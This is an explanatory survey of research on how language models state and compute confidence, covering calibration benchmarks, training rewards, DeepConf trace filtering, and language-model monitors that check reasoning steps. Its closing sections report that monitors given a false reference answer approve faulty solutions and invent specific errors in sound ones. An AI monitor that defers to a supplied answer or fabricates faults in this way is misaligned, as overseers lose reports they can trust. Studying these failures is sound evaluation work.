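| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.34 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

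The first three Brier scores are almost the same, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got much of its score by answering more questions correctly. Its stated confidence improves on the constant by only 0.04, compared with 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.10 for the volunteer, so the volunteer's stated confidence was the most informative of the three. There was only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The last two models in the table would have scored better with the constant than with the confidence they stated.

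Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly all its answers, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions. The best models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they usually stated 25% but were right far more often than that. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort. Its score at high effort was 0.121, too close to the standard-effort score to separate with 200 questions.

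*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but mostly underconfident on easy science questions. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

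Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability. Between the 1-year and 20-year ranges, the models' average stated probability rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability rose much more, from 9.6% to 92.0%.

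Models' overconfidence on hard questions may be a statistical effect. If stated confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder, which is enough to produce overconfidence. In practice, an answer given with 80% confidence is less likely to be right on a hard question than on an easy one.

The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.04 against 0.15. The two groups were almost equally accurate (54% and 53%), so higher accuracy doesn't explain the gap. The reasoning models' stated confidence also followed the true probability more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.48.

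Like people, the models tended to state round numbers. The chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases and the reasoning models in 61.1%. Rounding probably isn't the main source of calibration error, since rounding to the nearest 5% shifts a number by at most 2.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (98.8% of the time versus 48.9%) but had a lower ECE (0.06 versus 0.10). Rounding does lose detail, because answers with the same stated confidence can't be ranked against each other.

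The newest models in these two studies are Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and both developers have since released newer models. The figures are therefore a poor guide to any particular current model, especially since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

### Where the number comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested two hypotheses. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, a model computes its confidence only when asked for it, using the question and the answer. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, the model computes its confidence while it answers, stores the result in its hidden states and retrieves it if asked.

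Most of the experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. The prompt showed a question and the model's earlier answer, then asked for one of ten confidence classes without any reasoning. The two important tokens in this prompt are the newline directly after the answer and the final colon, after which the model writes its confidence. A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, and the request for confidence comes after the newline, so any confidence signal at the newline can't be a response to that request.

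In the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of the 25 least confident trials from that of the 25 most confident. They used only trials with correct answers so that the difference would not reflect correctness. Adding the resulting vector at the newline raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. Doing the same at the next token had no effect.

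Patching tests whether a single hidden state is enough to restore confidence. The researchers replaced the input for every answer token with an average from other trials. This removed the information about the answer, and stated confidence dropped to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered none.

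Ablation instead tests whether the model needs that hidden state. The researchers left the answer in place and replaced one hidden state with an average over confident and unconfident trials. Doing this at the newline partly disrupted the stated confidence.

These results don't show whether the newline holds a confidence signal or just the content of the answer. The swap experiment tests this by moving the newline's hidden state from one question to another. Moving a state from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence trial lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. The question and answer in the text stayed the same, and the shifts were larger than those from swaps between trials with similar confidence.

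| Experiment | Effect at the newline | Effect at the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Partial recovery, best at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery, after layer 30 |
| Ablation | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 |
| Swap | Shift towards the other trial, most at layer 26 | Same shift, at later layers |

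In each case the newline has its effect at earlier layers than the colon, as expected if the signal travels from the newline to the colon. To trace the signal's route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens over 12 layers at a time, using a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of trials, no more than in a control test. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed it in about 21%, with the peak at layers 30–36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed it in about 20%, with the peak at layers 22–28. The signal thus seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

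The signal can also travel by routes other than the newline. With the longer prompt, blocking the colon's access to the newline had no effect, probably because the signal can also pass through the hundred or more tokens in between. When the researchers cut all later tokens off from the last token of the answer, half of the reports changed. When they left only the newline's access in place, 20% changed, so the newline carries much, but not all, of the signal. Kumaran and colleagues think cached retrieval is the main mechanism but allow that there may be others.

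### More than token probabilities, but not more accurate

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal only summarises the token probabilities of the answer. They predicted the stated confidence from six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and lowest log probability. Together the six explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and adding the newline's hidden state at layer 40 explained another 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, whose hidden state produces the answer's first token, did not affect stated confidence. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, using a separate computation from the one that produces the answer.

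This finding concerns what determines the model's stated confidence and doesn't measure how accurate that confidence is. The extra 38% is variance in what the model states, and some of it may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. In these tests, Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12. The average log probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, so stated confidence was slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though it supposedly reflects a richer evaluation.

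The main experiments also suppress the reasoning trace that most current models would write. Kumaran and colleagues repeated some of them on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping at the newline still worked, but ablating the newline no longer disrupted the report. Probes found information about the stated confidence throughout the trace, with more towards the end, so it could probably reach the colon from there. Magistral's stated confidence was "Almost certain" in about 92% of cases, which left few low-confidence trials.

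### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

A model might also have good information about its accuracy but not use it when it states its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue this in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, based on experiments on three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

One probe was trained to predict how often a model would solve a question, measured over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model would state. Both read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt for that test did not mention confidence.

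The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 (the same) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). The cosine similarity between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction stayed below 0.04 at every layer. After Miao and Ungar removed ten directions related to accuracy from the hidden states, the confidence probe kept 96–99% of its explanatory power. They conclude that the model has the information it needs for a calibrated report but does not use it when stating its confidence.

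Two directions at right angles can still carry related information, just as height and weight are separate axes on a chart but tall people tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar found a weak correlation between the two sets of directions, usually between 0.23 and 0.36 and at most 0.40. The result also depends on how one defines a direction. When they used the difference between average hidden states instead of probe weights, the similarity reached 0.26 for prompts that asked only for a confidence rating.

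It fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and also solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and say that reasoning disrupts the report. However, their combined prompt asks for the confidence first and the solution afterwards, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning had taken place. They therefore measured the effect of a request to solve the problem, which may be important, rather than the effect of reasoning.

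Their proposed repair separates the two tasks. A probe estimates the model's chance of solving the question, and steering then pushes the stated confidence towards that estimate in a separate run. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B. These figures compare average confidence with average accuracy on each question, over 50 runs of each. They show that the steered confidence follows question difficulty, but they don't show whether it could distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

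### Do the two findings conflict?

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a report of a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe it as largely detached from accuracy. Much of the apparent conflict comes from when and what they measured. Miao and Ungar's probe is applied before the model answers, so it can only estimate how often the model will solve the question. The signal at Gemma's newline comes after the answer, so it can depend on that particular answer. The interventions show that this signal controls the stated confidence, but not that the signal is accurate. A model could compute a confidence signal while answering, store it and report it faithfully even if the signal followed accuracy only loosely. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 is consistent with this possibility.

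Researchers still disagree about what causes poor calibration. Miao and Ungar attribute it to a failure to read out what the model knows, not a lack of knowledge. But if the stated confidence faithfully reproduces a stored evaluation, the evaluation itself may be at fault, and reading it out better would not help. One could test this by training probes for correctness and for stated confidence at the newline token of the same model and comparing their directions. Kumaran and colleagues trained both probes there but reported only how well each one worked, not the angle between them.

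Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models reported their confidence better, whereas Miao and Ungar found that reasoning makes stated confidence worse. Differences in setup may explain the disagreement. Miao and Ungar used base models that had no training in long reasoning and had to state their confidence before solving anything. A model that states its confidence after its reasoning trace can take the trace into account.

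### Why a squared-error reward favours the true probability

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and expressing doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtract the squared error of that number:

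$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, 1 or 0, and the subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Then $y$ is 1 with probability $p$, and the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability that its answer is right. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives 0.20.

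The square matters. If the penalty were the plain difference between confidence and outcome, the average penalty for the same answer would be 0.48 at a stated confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 at 1, so the model would do best to claim certainty. A logarithmic penalty does favour the true probability, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than one that might be right. An answer with an even chance of being right would score at most $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0. Under the squared penalty, the first scores 0.25 and the second still scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that other scoring rules that favour the true probability also work if their penalties are bounded.

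### What training has achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs to create uncertainty. Compared with the usual reward, the new reward reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. The gain was smaller on other kinds of questions, where the ECE was still 0.21. Token probabilities again ranked answers well. In the model trained with the usual reward, the average probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, though its ECE was 0.36.

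Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. Wang and colleagues found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before this kind of training, even though many of their answers were wrong. They prove that the push towards or away from a given value is proportional to how often the model already writes it:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

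where $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating the value $i$, $\eta_i$ is the raw score behind that probability, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating the value and $J$ is the average reward overall. If 0.3 is the right number but the model writes it once in a thousand responses, training hardly reinforces it. After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

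CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale by imitation before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the share of answers that are right and its own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 40% of the answers to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, which still averages 0.4. The training data contain the same number of responses for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all of these responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to copy mistakes.

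In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so the target is the share of its attempts at that question that succeed. After it answers, the target is whether that answer is right. Wang, Ma and Liu combined Damani and colleagues' reward with a full distribution over answers and penalised distributions that don't sum to 1.

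The table compares each method with Damani and colleagues' reward alone, as the researchers themselves ran it. The models and questions differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Model and questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT first | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 |
| Confidence before and after reasoning | Command R7B, mathematics | 0.09 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.81 |
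| Full distribution | Qwen3-4B, open questions | 0.25 → 0.09 | 0.74 → 0.75 |

Calibration improved more than discrimination, most clearly in the last row. The figures in the second row may slightly overstate performance, because Finlay and colleagues chose the best stage of training using the same questions on which they report results. When they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before answering, its results resembled System A's, with an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.51.

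Comparing the two confidence numbers for each response shows what the reasoning adds. On questions unlike those in its training, Command R7B's second number was on average 5.0 percentage points higher than its first when its answer was right, and 3.6 points lower when the answer was wrong. The second number therefore depends on the particular attempt, but the typical adjustment is small.

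## Does token confidence during reasoning predict whether the answer is right?

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, a method that tracks token probabilities while a model reasons and stops any trace that looks weak. It is meant to improve majority voting, in which a model writes many traces for one question and the most common final answer is chosen.

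### How DeepConf works

DeepConf first computes a token confidence at each position $t$ of the trace. It takes the $k$ most likely next tokens, with probabilities $p_t^{(1)}$ to $p_t^{(k)}$, and averages their negative logarithms:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_t^{(j)}$$

Token confidence is high when the distribution is peaked, because the average covers the $k$ most likely tokens and not just the chosen one. With $k = 3$ and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the two runners-up each contribute 4.6 and the token confidence is 3.1. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 1.1. The value mostly depends on how improbable the runners-up are. It can be used to rank traces, but it has no fixed upper limit, so it isn't the probability that the answer is right.

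Single tokens fluctuate a lot, so DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window of the last $w$ tokens, usually 2,048. The trace's score is its lowest window average:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} C_i, \qquad S = \min_t G_t$$

Fu and colleagues chose the minimum because an average over the whole trace can hide a short stretch where the reasoning breaks down. They also tested other scores, including tail confidence, the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

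When all the traces are finished, DeepConf keeps those with the highest scores, either the top 10% or the top 90%, and holds a vote in which each trace counts in proportion to its score. The other version saves computation by stopping traces early:

1. The model writes 16 complete traces for the question.
2. Their scores set a threshold. In the aggressive setting, only the top 10% of these traces reach it.
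3. The model writes further traces, and the program stops any trace as soon as its window average falls below the threshold.
4. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, or when the model has started 512 traces.

### Accuracy and token savings

Fu and colleagues tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, mostly on recent mathematics competitions. The table shows the accuracy of a vote among all 512 finished traces, then among only the top 10% by each score. AIME is an American school competition, and HMMT is a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.

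| Model and competition | All traces | Top 10% by lowest window | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.0% | 88.9% |
| Average of 23 model and test pairs | 83.0% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

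The paper's best-known result, 99.9%, comes from tail confidence, not from the lowest window. These competitions have about 30 problems each, so the gain from 97.0% to 99.9% is less than one problem (3.3 percentage points). The average gain is about 1.5 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer.

The gain comes from the filtering. Weighting all 512 votes by lowest-window confidence, without filtering, left the average at 83.0%. But keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest confidence over their first tenth lowered the average to 81.9%.

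Early stopping in the aggressive setting cut token use by 44% to 85% for three of the models on four competitions, compared with a vote among 512 full traces. Accuracy changed by −0.9 to +7.8 points. Much of the reduction in tokens comes from ending sampling once the answers agree, which could also be done with an ordinary majority vote. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the full vote used 200 million tokens. Stopping weak traces reduced this to 140 million, and ending sampling at 95% agreement reduced it to 66 million.

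### Trace length as a rival explanation

Trace length is a simpler measure that also predicts whether an answer is right. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) show in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that longer traces more often end in wrong answers. For one 32-billion-parameter model, length had an average AUROC of 0.73 on ten sets of questions, against 0.74 for sequence probability. Length was still somewhat predictive among questions that GPT-4o rated as similarly difficult.

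One suspected reason that length predicts whether an answer is right was GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so it penalizes long wrong answers less. But when Devic and colleagues trained a model with a version that lacks this division, length became a slightly better predictor.

Wrong traces also tend to be longer when a model attempts the same question several times. *ShorterBetter* (2025) tested two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 150 mathematics problems, with ten responses per problem. On problems with both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones were on average 5,541 tokens longer for one model and 5,910 for the other.

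How well the length of a reasoning trace predicts accuracy depends on the model and the questions. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a set of competition problems was 93% among fairly short traces and 44% among the longest tenth, while Qwen3's accuracy hardly changed with length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight models and found that the AUROC of length fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on questions unlike the original mathematics set.

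If uncertain traces are both longer and lower in token confidence, a confidence score might predict correctness only because it reflects length. Mallappa (2026) tests this in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, an audit of DeepConf. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 traces for each of 500 problems, 200 competition mathematics problems from MATH500 and 300 grade-school ones from GSM8K. The AUROC compares only traces for the same problem and excludes traces that reached the 8,192-token limit without an answer.

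To control for trace length, Mallappa regressed the score on the logarithm of length within each problem and computed the AUROC of the residuals.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length predicted correctness better than the lowest-window confidence score on MATH500 and about equally well on GSM8K. After controlling for length, the confidence score was no better than chance on either set. This shows that the score added no predictive information beyond length here, but it doesn't show that length causes errors. A model whose reasoning has gone wrong may both write more and have lower token confidence, in which case controlling for length would also remove some of the real signal.

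Token confidence varied slightly more from one token to the next in wrong traces than in correct ones. A score based on this variation still weakly predicted correctness after Mallappa removed the effect of trace length, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets. Combining the score with length did not improve the ranking over length alone.

### Why the lowest window falls as a trace grows

The minimum of a sequence can only stay the same or fall as the sequence gets longer. A long trace has more chances to contain a low-confidence window, even if its confidence is no lower overall. In the early-stopping version, it also has more chances to fall below the threshold.

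How far the minimum falls depends on how slowly confidence drifts. The confidence that Mallappa measured drifts over hundreds or thousands of tokens, so averaging over 2,048 tokens removes little of this movement. If each token's confidence were independent, the same averaging would shrink the fluctuations by a factor of $\sqrt{2048}$, or about 45. Every window would then have nearly the same average, and a longer reasoning trace would hardly lower the minimum.

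Mallappa checked this within individual traces, so differences between right and wrong traces can't explain the result. As the program read from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens into a MATH500 trace, confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74 on average. Shuffling the tokens' confidence values, which removes the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. In an artificial signal with the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations but random timing, the lowest window fell by 1.10. The drift is therefore enough to explain the whole effect without a breakdown in the reasoning.

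This explanation fits MATH500 better than GSM8K. Among correct MATH500 traces, the lowest window's confidence had a rank correlation of −0.50 with trace length, compared with −0.08 for average confidence over the whole trace. On GSM8K, 75% of the answered traces were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so they had only one window and their lowest-window confidence was the same as their average. The average itself fell with length on GSM8K.

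### Does the result hold for larger models?

The audit used one small model, and even on MATH500, 44% of the answered traces were shorter than the window. The AUROCs come from the 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems that had both right and wrong answers. Traces in Fu and colleagues' AIME 2024 tests averaged roughly 13,000 to 23,000 tokens, going by their token totals. Mallappa accepts that confidence filtering may work in that setting.

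The audit's voting results are also only weak evidence against filtering. On MATH500, the majority vote was right on 92.0% of problems, and at least one of the 16 traces was right on 92.5%, so perfect filtering could have gained only one problem in 200. On GSM8K, it could have gained seven percentage points, but no score improved accuracy consistently. In simulated early stopping on MATH500, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy with half the full compute, while the best stopping rule gave 88.4%.

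The closest test on larger models is in *U-Space*, where Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty scores on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small. They sorted the answers into ten groups of similar length and computed the AUROC within each group. The AUROC for length alone fell from 0.69 to 0.52, as expected when answers in a group are about equally long. DeepConf's fell only from 0.68 to 0.66, so length explains little of its ability to predict correctness. DeepConf did about as well as semantic entropy, which needs ten sampled answers, but hardly better than the average token entropy of the trace.

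This result and Mallappa's, which appears to be the opposite, come from different comparisons. Braun and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so their AUROC may partly reflect question difficulty, while Mallappa compared attempts at the same question. Neither study ran the within-question test on a large model with the effect of length removed. That test would settle whether the audit's conclusion extends to the models DeepConf was built for.

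Other studies support the distinction between weighting votes by confidence and filtering out low-confidence traces. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. None was significantly better than a plain majority vote, and the weighted vote picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. Althoubi did not test filtering, but *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) did. Its averages imply that keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence gained about 3.7 points over majority voting, compared with 0.6 for weighting by average confidence. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on websites, and reports 43.8% success with the best DeepConf variant and 43.2% with majority voting.

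Repetitive text can also mislead a confidence filter, because it is easy to predict. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a trace's confidence as the average probability of its least probable tokens, and found that many of Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces contained a short solution followed by repetition. The most confident tenth of traces had the right answer 79.3% of the time, but an automated judge scored their reasoning 69.7 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the most confident half.

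### What a dip at "Wait" shows

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Alternatively" before they go back over earlier work. Fu and colleagues suggest that repeated low-confidence words like these disrupt the reasoning and lead to errors. Mallappa found that on MATH500, token confidence at these words dropped to about 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's average and recovered over roughly 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in right and wrong traces, so a single dip doesn't help predict whether the answer will be right.

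Wrong traces did have slightly more of these words than correct ones, with 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on MATH500 and 7.7 against 6.9 on GSM8K. A single dip is also too short to affect DeepConf much. Even if confidence stayed at its lowest point for all 50 tokens, the average over 2,048 tokens would fall by only about 0.03 standard deviations, so it takes many dips or a longer decline to produce a low window.

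Devic and colleagues describe such words as forking tokens, which tend to appear where the model's next-token entropy is high and the text could easily have continued in another way. This entropy measures uncertainty only about the next token, so it can be high whether the model is about to correct a mistake, abandon a sound argument or check a result that was already right.

Counting forking tokens predicts correctness about as well as length does, mostly because longer traces contain more of them. In the reasoning models Devic and colleagues studied, the number of forking tokens and the length of the trace had a median rank correlation above 0.8. Althoubi used the number of words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answers to competition mathematics were right. The AUROC was 0.81, but it fell to 0.47 after he removed the effect of length.

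## What can be learned from reading the written reasoning?

Reading a model's reasoning trace can show where the reasoning goes wrong and why, which a single score can't. Token probabilities, trace length and counts of words such as "wait" are all computed without checking the statements in the trace. Traces are often too long for people to check by hand, so researchers usually have a second language model do it.

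### How a model checks each step

The simplest text monitor is an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt. The one in *PRISM* (2026) receives the problem, the reasoning divided into numbered steps, and the proposed answer. For each step it writes a note of at most 12 words and gives a mark: +1 for a correct step that advances the solution, 0 for a correct step that doesn't, and −1 for a step that is wrong or depends on a wrong one. It also marks the final answer.

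A process reward model is a model trained to judge steps. The name comes from its use in training, where its verdicts can serve as a reward for another model. *ScalePRM* (2025) contrasts it with an outcome reward model, which outputs only "Yes" or "No" for the final answer. For a solution with $n$ steps, a process reward model outputs

$$(v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_n, y)$$

where $v_i$ is the verdict on step $i$ and $y$ is the verdict on the answer. Some versions also write a reason before each verdict.

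Suppose a model calculates 15% of 80 by taking 10% as 8 and 5% as 5, and answers 13. A confidence score of 0.4 would only indicate that the answer is doubtful, while a verifier that marks "5% is 5" as the error shows the reader which step to check.

Training such a verifier requires a label for every step. PRM800K, a set of human labels for mathematics, needed about 800,000 of them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an automatic alternative called Math-Shepherd. From each step, a model samples $N$ continuations with final answers $a_1$ to $a_N$, and the label is the share that reach the reference answer $v^*$:

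$$\text{label} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j = v^*]$$

If six of eight continuations from a step reach the reference answer, the step gets a label of 0.75. The label measures how often the model reaches the right answer from that step, not whether the step is true, so a false step that the model usually corrects later would get a high label.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A model writes a proof in which every step in ordinary prose comes with a formal version, and Lean checks the formal steps in order. Steps before the first failure are labelled correct, and the failed step and all later ones are labelled incorrect. A second model screens out failures that concern only the formal syntax. The resulting dataset has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. The finished verifier reads only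 the prose.

The table compares three versions of a small model with commercial models given only a prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of faulty proofs rejected, so random guessing scores about 50%.

| | Every step labelled correctly | First error found | Balanced accuracy, olympiad proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 48.2% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
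| Qwen3-4B, human labels | 60.3% | 43.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Lean labels | 74.7% | 47.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3% | 47.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% | 47.6% | 81.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3% | 48.6% | 85.4% |

Training on Lean's labels brought the small model close to the commercial ones on the first two tests, but not on olympiad proofs. On ProcessBench, another test, the version trained on human labels did better. Some of Lean's labels are wrong. Claude Opus 5 audited 60 steps labelled as errors, from the two most common mathematical classes, and judged 26 of them sound. In most of those 26, only the formal version of the step had failed. Wrong labels may therefore explain part of the gap to 100% in the first column.

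### When the monitor already knows the answer

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors check the reasoning or mainly the conclusion. It used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps, 237 in total. The prompt asked for a complete solution, so the solutions are probably tidier than raw reasoning traces.

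Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated all 237. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing where each label came from. In the final labels, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step in the reasoning.

Eight monitors, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then read the solutions and reported whether each contained an error, where the first error was, and how confident they were. In the blind condition, they had only the problem and the solution. In another condition, the prompt also included the reference answer, described it as known to be correct, and warned that a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

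Giving the monitors the reference answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all of the gain in error detection came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the share flagged fell by 8 points. With so few solutions, the 95% confidence interval runs from −20 to +3 points, so this is only weak evidence of a decline.

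Comparing the final answer with the reference is enough to catch every wrong answer. A program that did only this would flag 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and none of the 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would be

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{83}{107} + \frac{130}{130}\right) \approx 0.888$$

which is better than the average monitor, although the program reads none of the reasoning. The comparison also hides differences in ability. Qwen3-32B was close to chance when blind, with a balanced accuracy of 0.528. With the reference answer, it caught 96% of the solutions with wrong answers, almost as many as Claude Fable 5 (99%).

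Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions the same and gave seven of the monitors a false reference answer. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the prompt presented the solution's own answer as the correct one. Monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than with the true reference, and 39 points fewer than without a reference. The best monitor, Claude Fable 5, flagged 83% without a reference and 19% with the false one. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error without a reference. It approved the same solution in 98 of these cases when given the false reference, compared with two when given the true one.

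The reverse test paired each of 50 sound solutions with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. This raised the share of solutions the monitor flagged by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor located the error at a particular step in the reasoning, not in the conclusion. A monitor can therefore give a specific location and explanation for a reasoning error that doesn't exist.

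Test questions come with reference answers, which researchers can easily give to the monitor. A published score obtained this way reflects both how well the monitor checks an argument and how well it compares two answers. A monitor can reasonably use a reliable reference, but a person with a new question has none, so the blind score, measured without references, is more relevant to them. References can also be wrong. Of 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that they judged incorrect or physically defective. A monitor that relies on such an answer will tend to approve solutions that repeat the mistake.

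Blind performance depended heavily on the monitor. DeepSeek-V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of solutions and had a balanced accuracy of 0.525, while Claude Fable 5 reached 0.844. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence that a solution contained an error had an AUROC of 0.90. Almost all the pairs of solutions compared to calculate this AUROC come from different questions, so question difficulty may account for part of the score.

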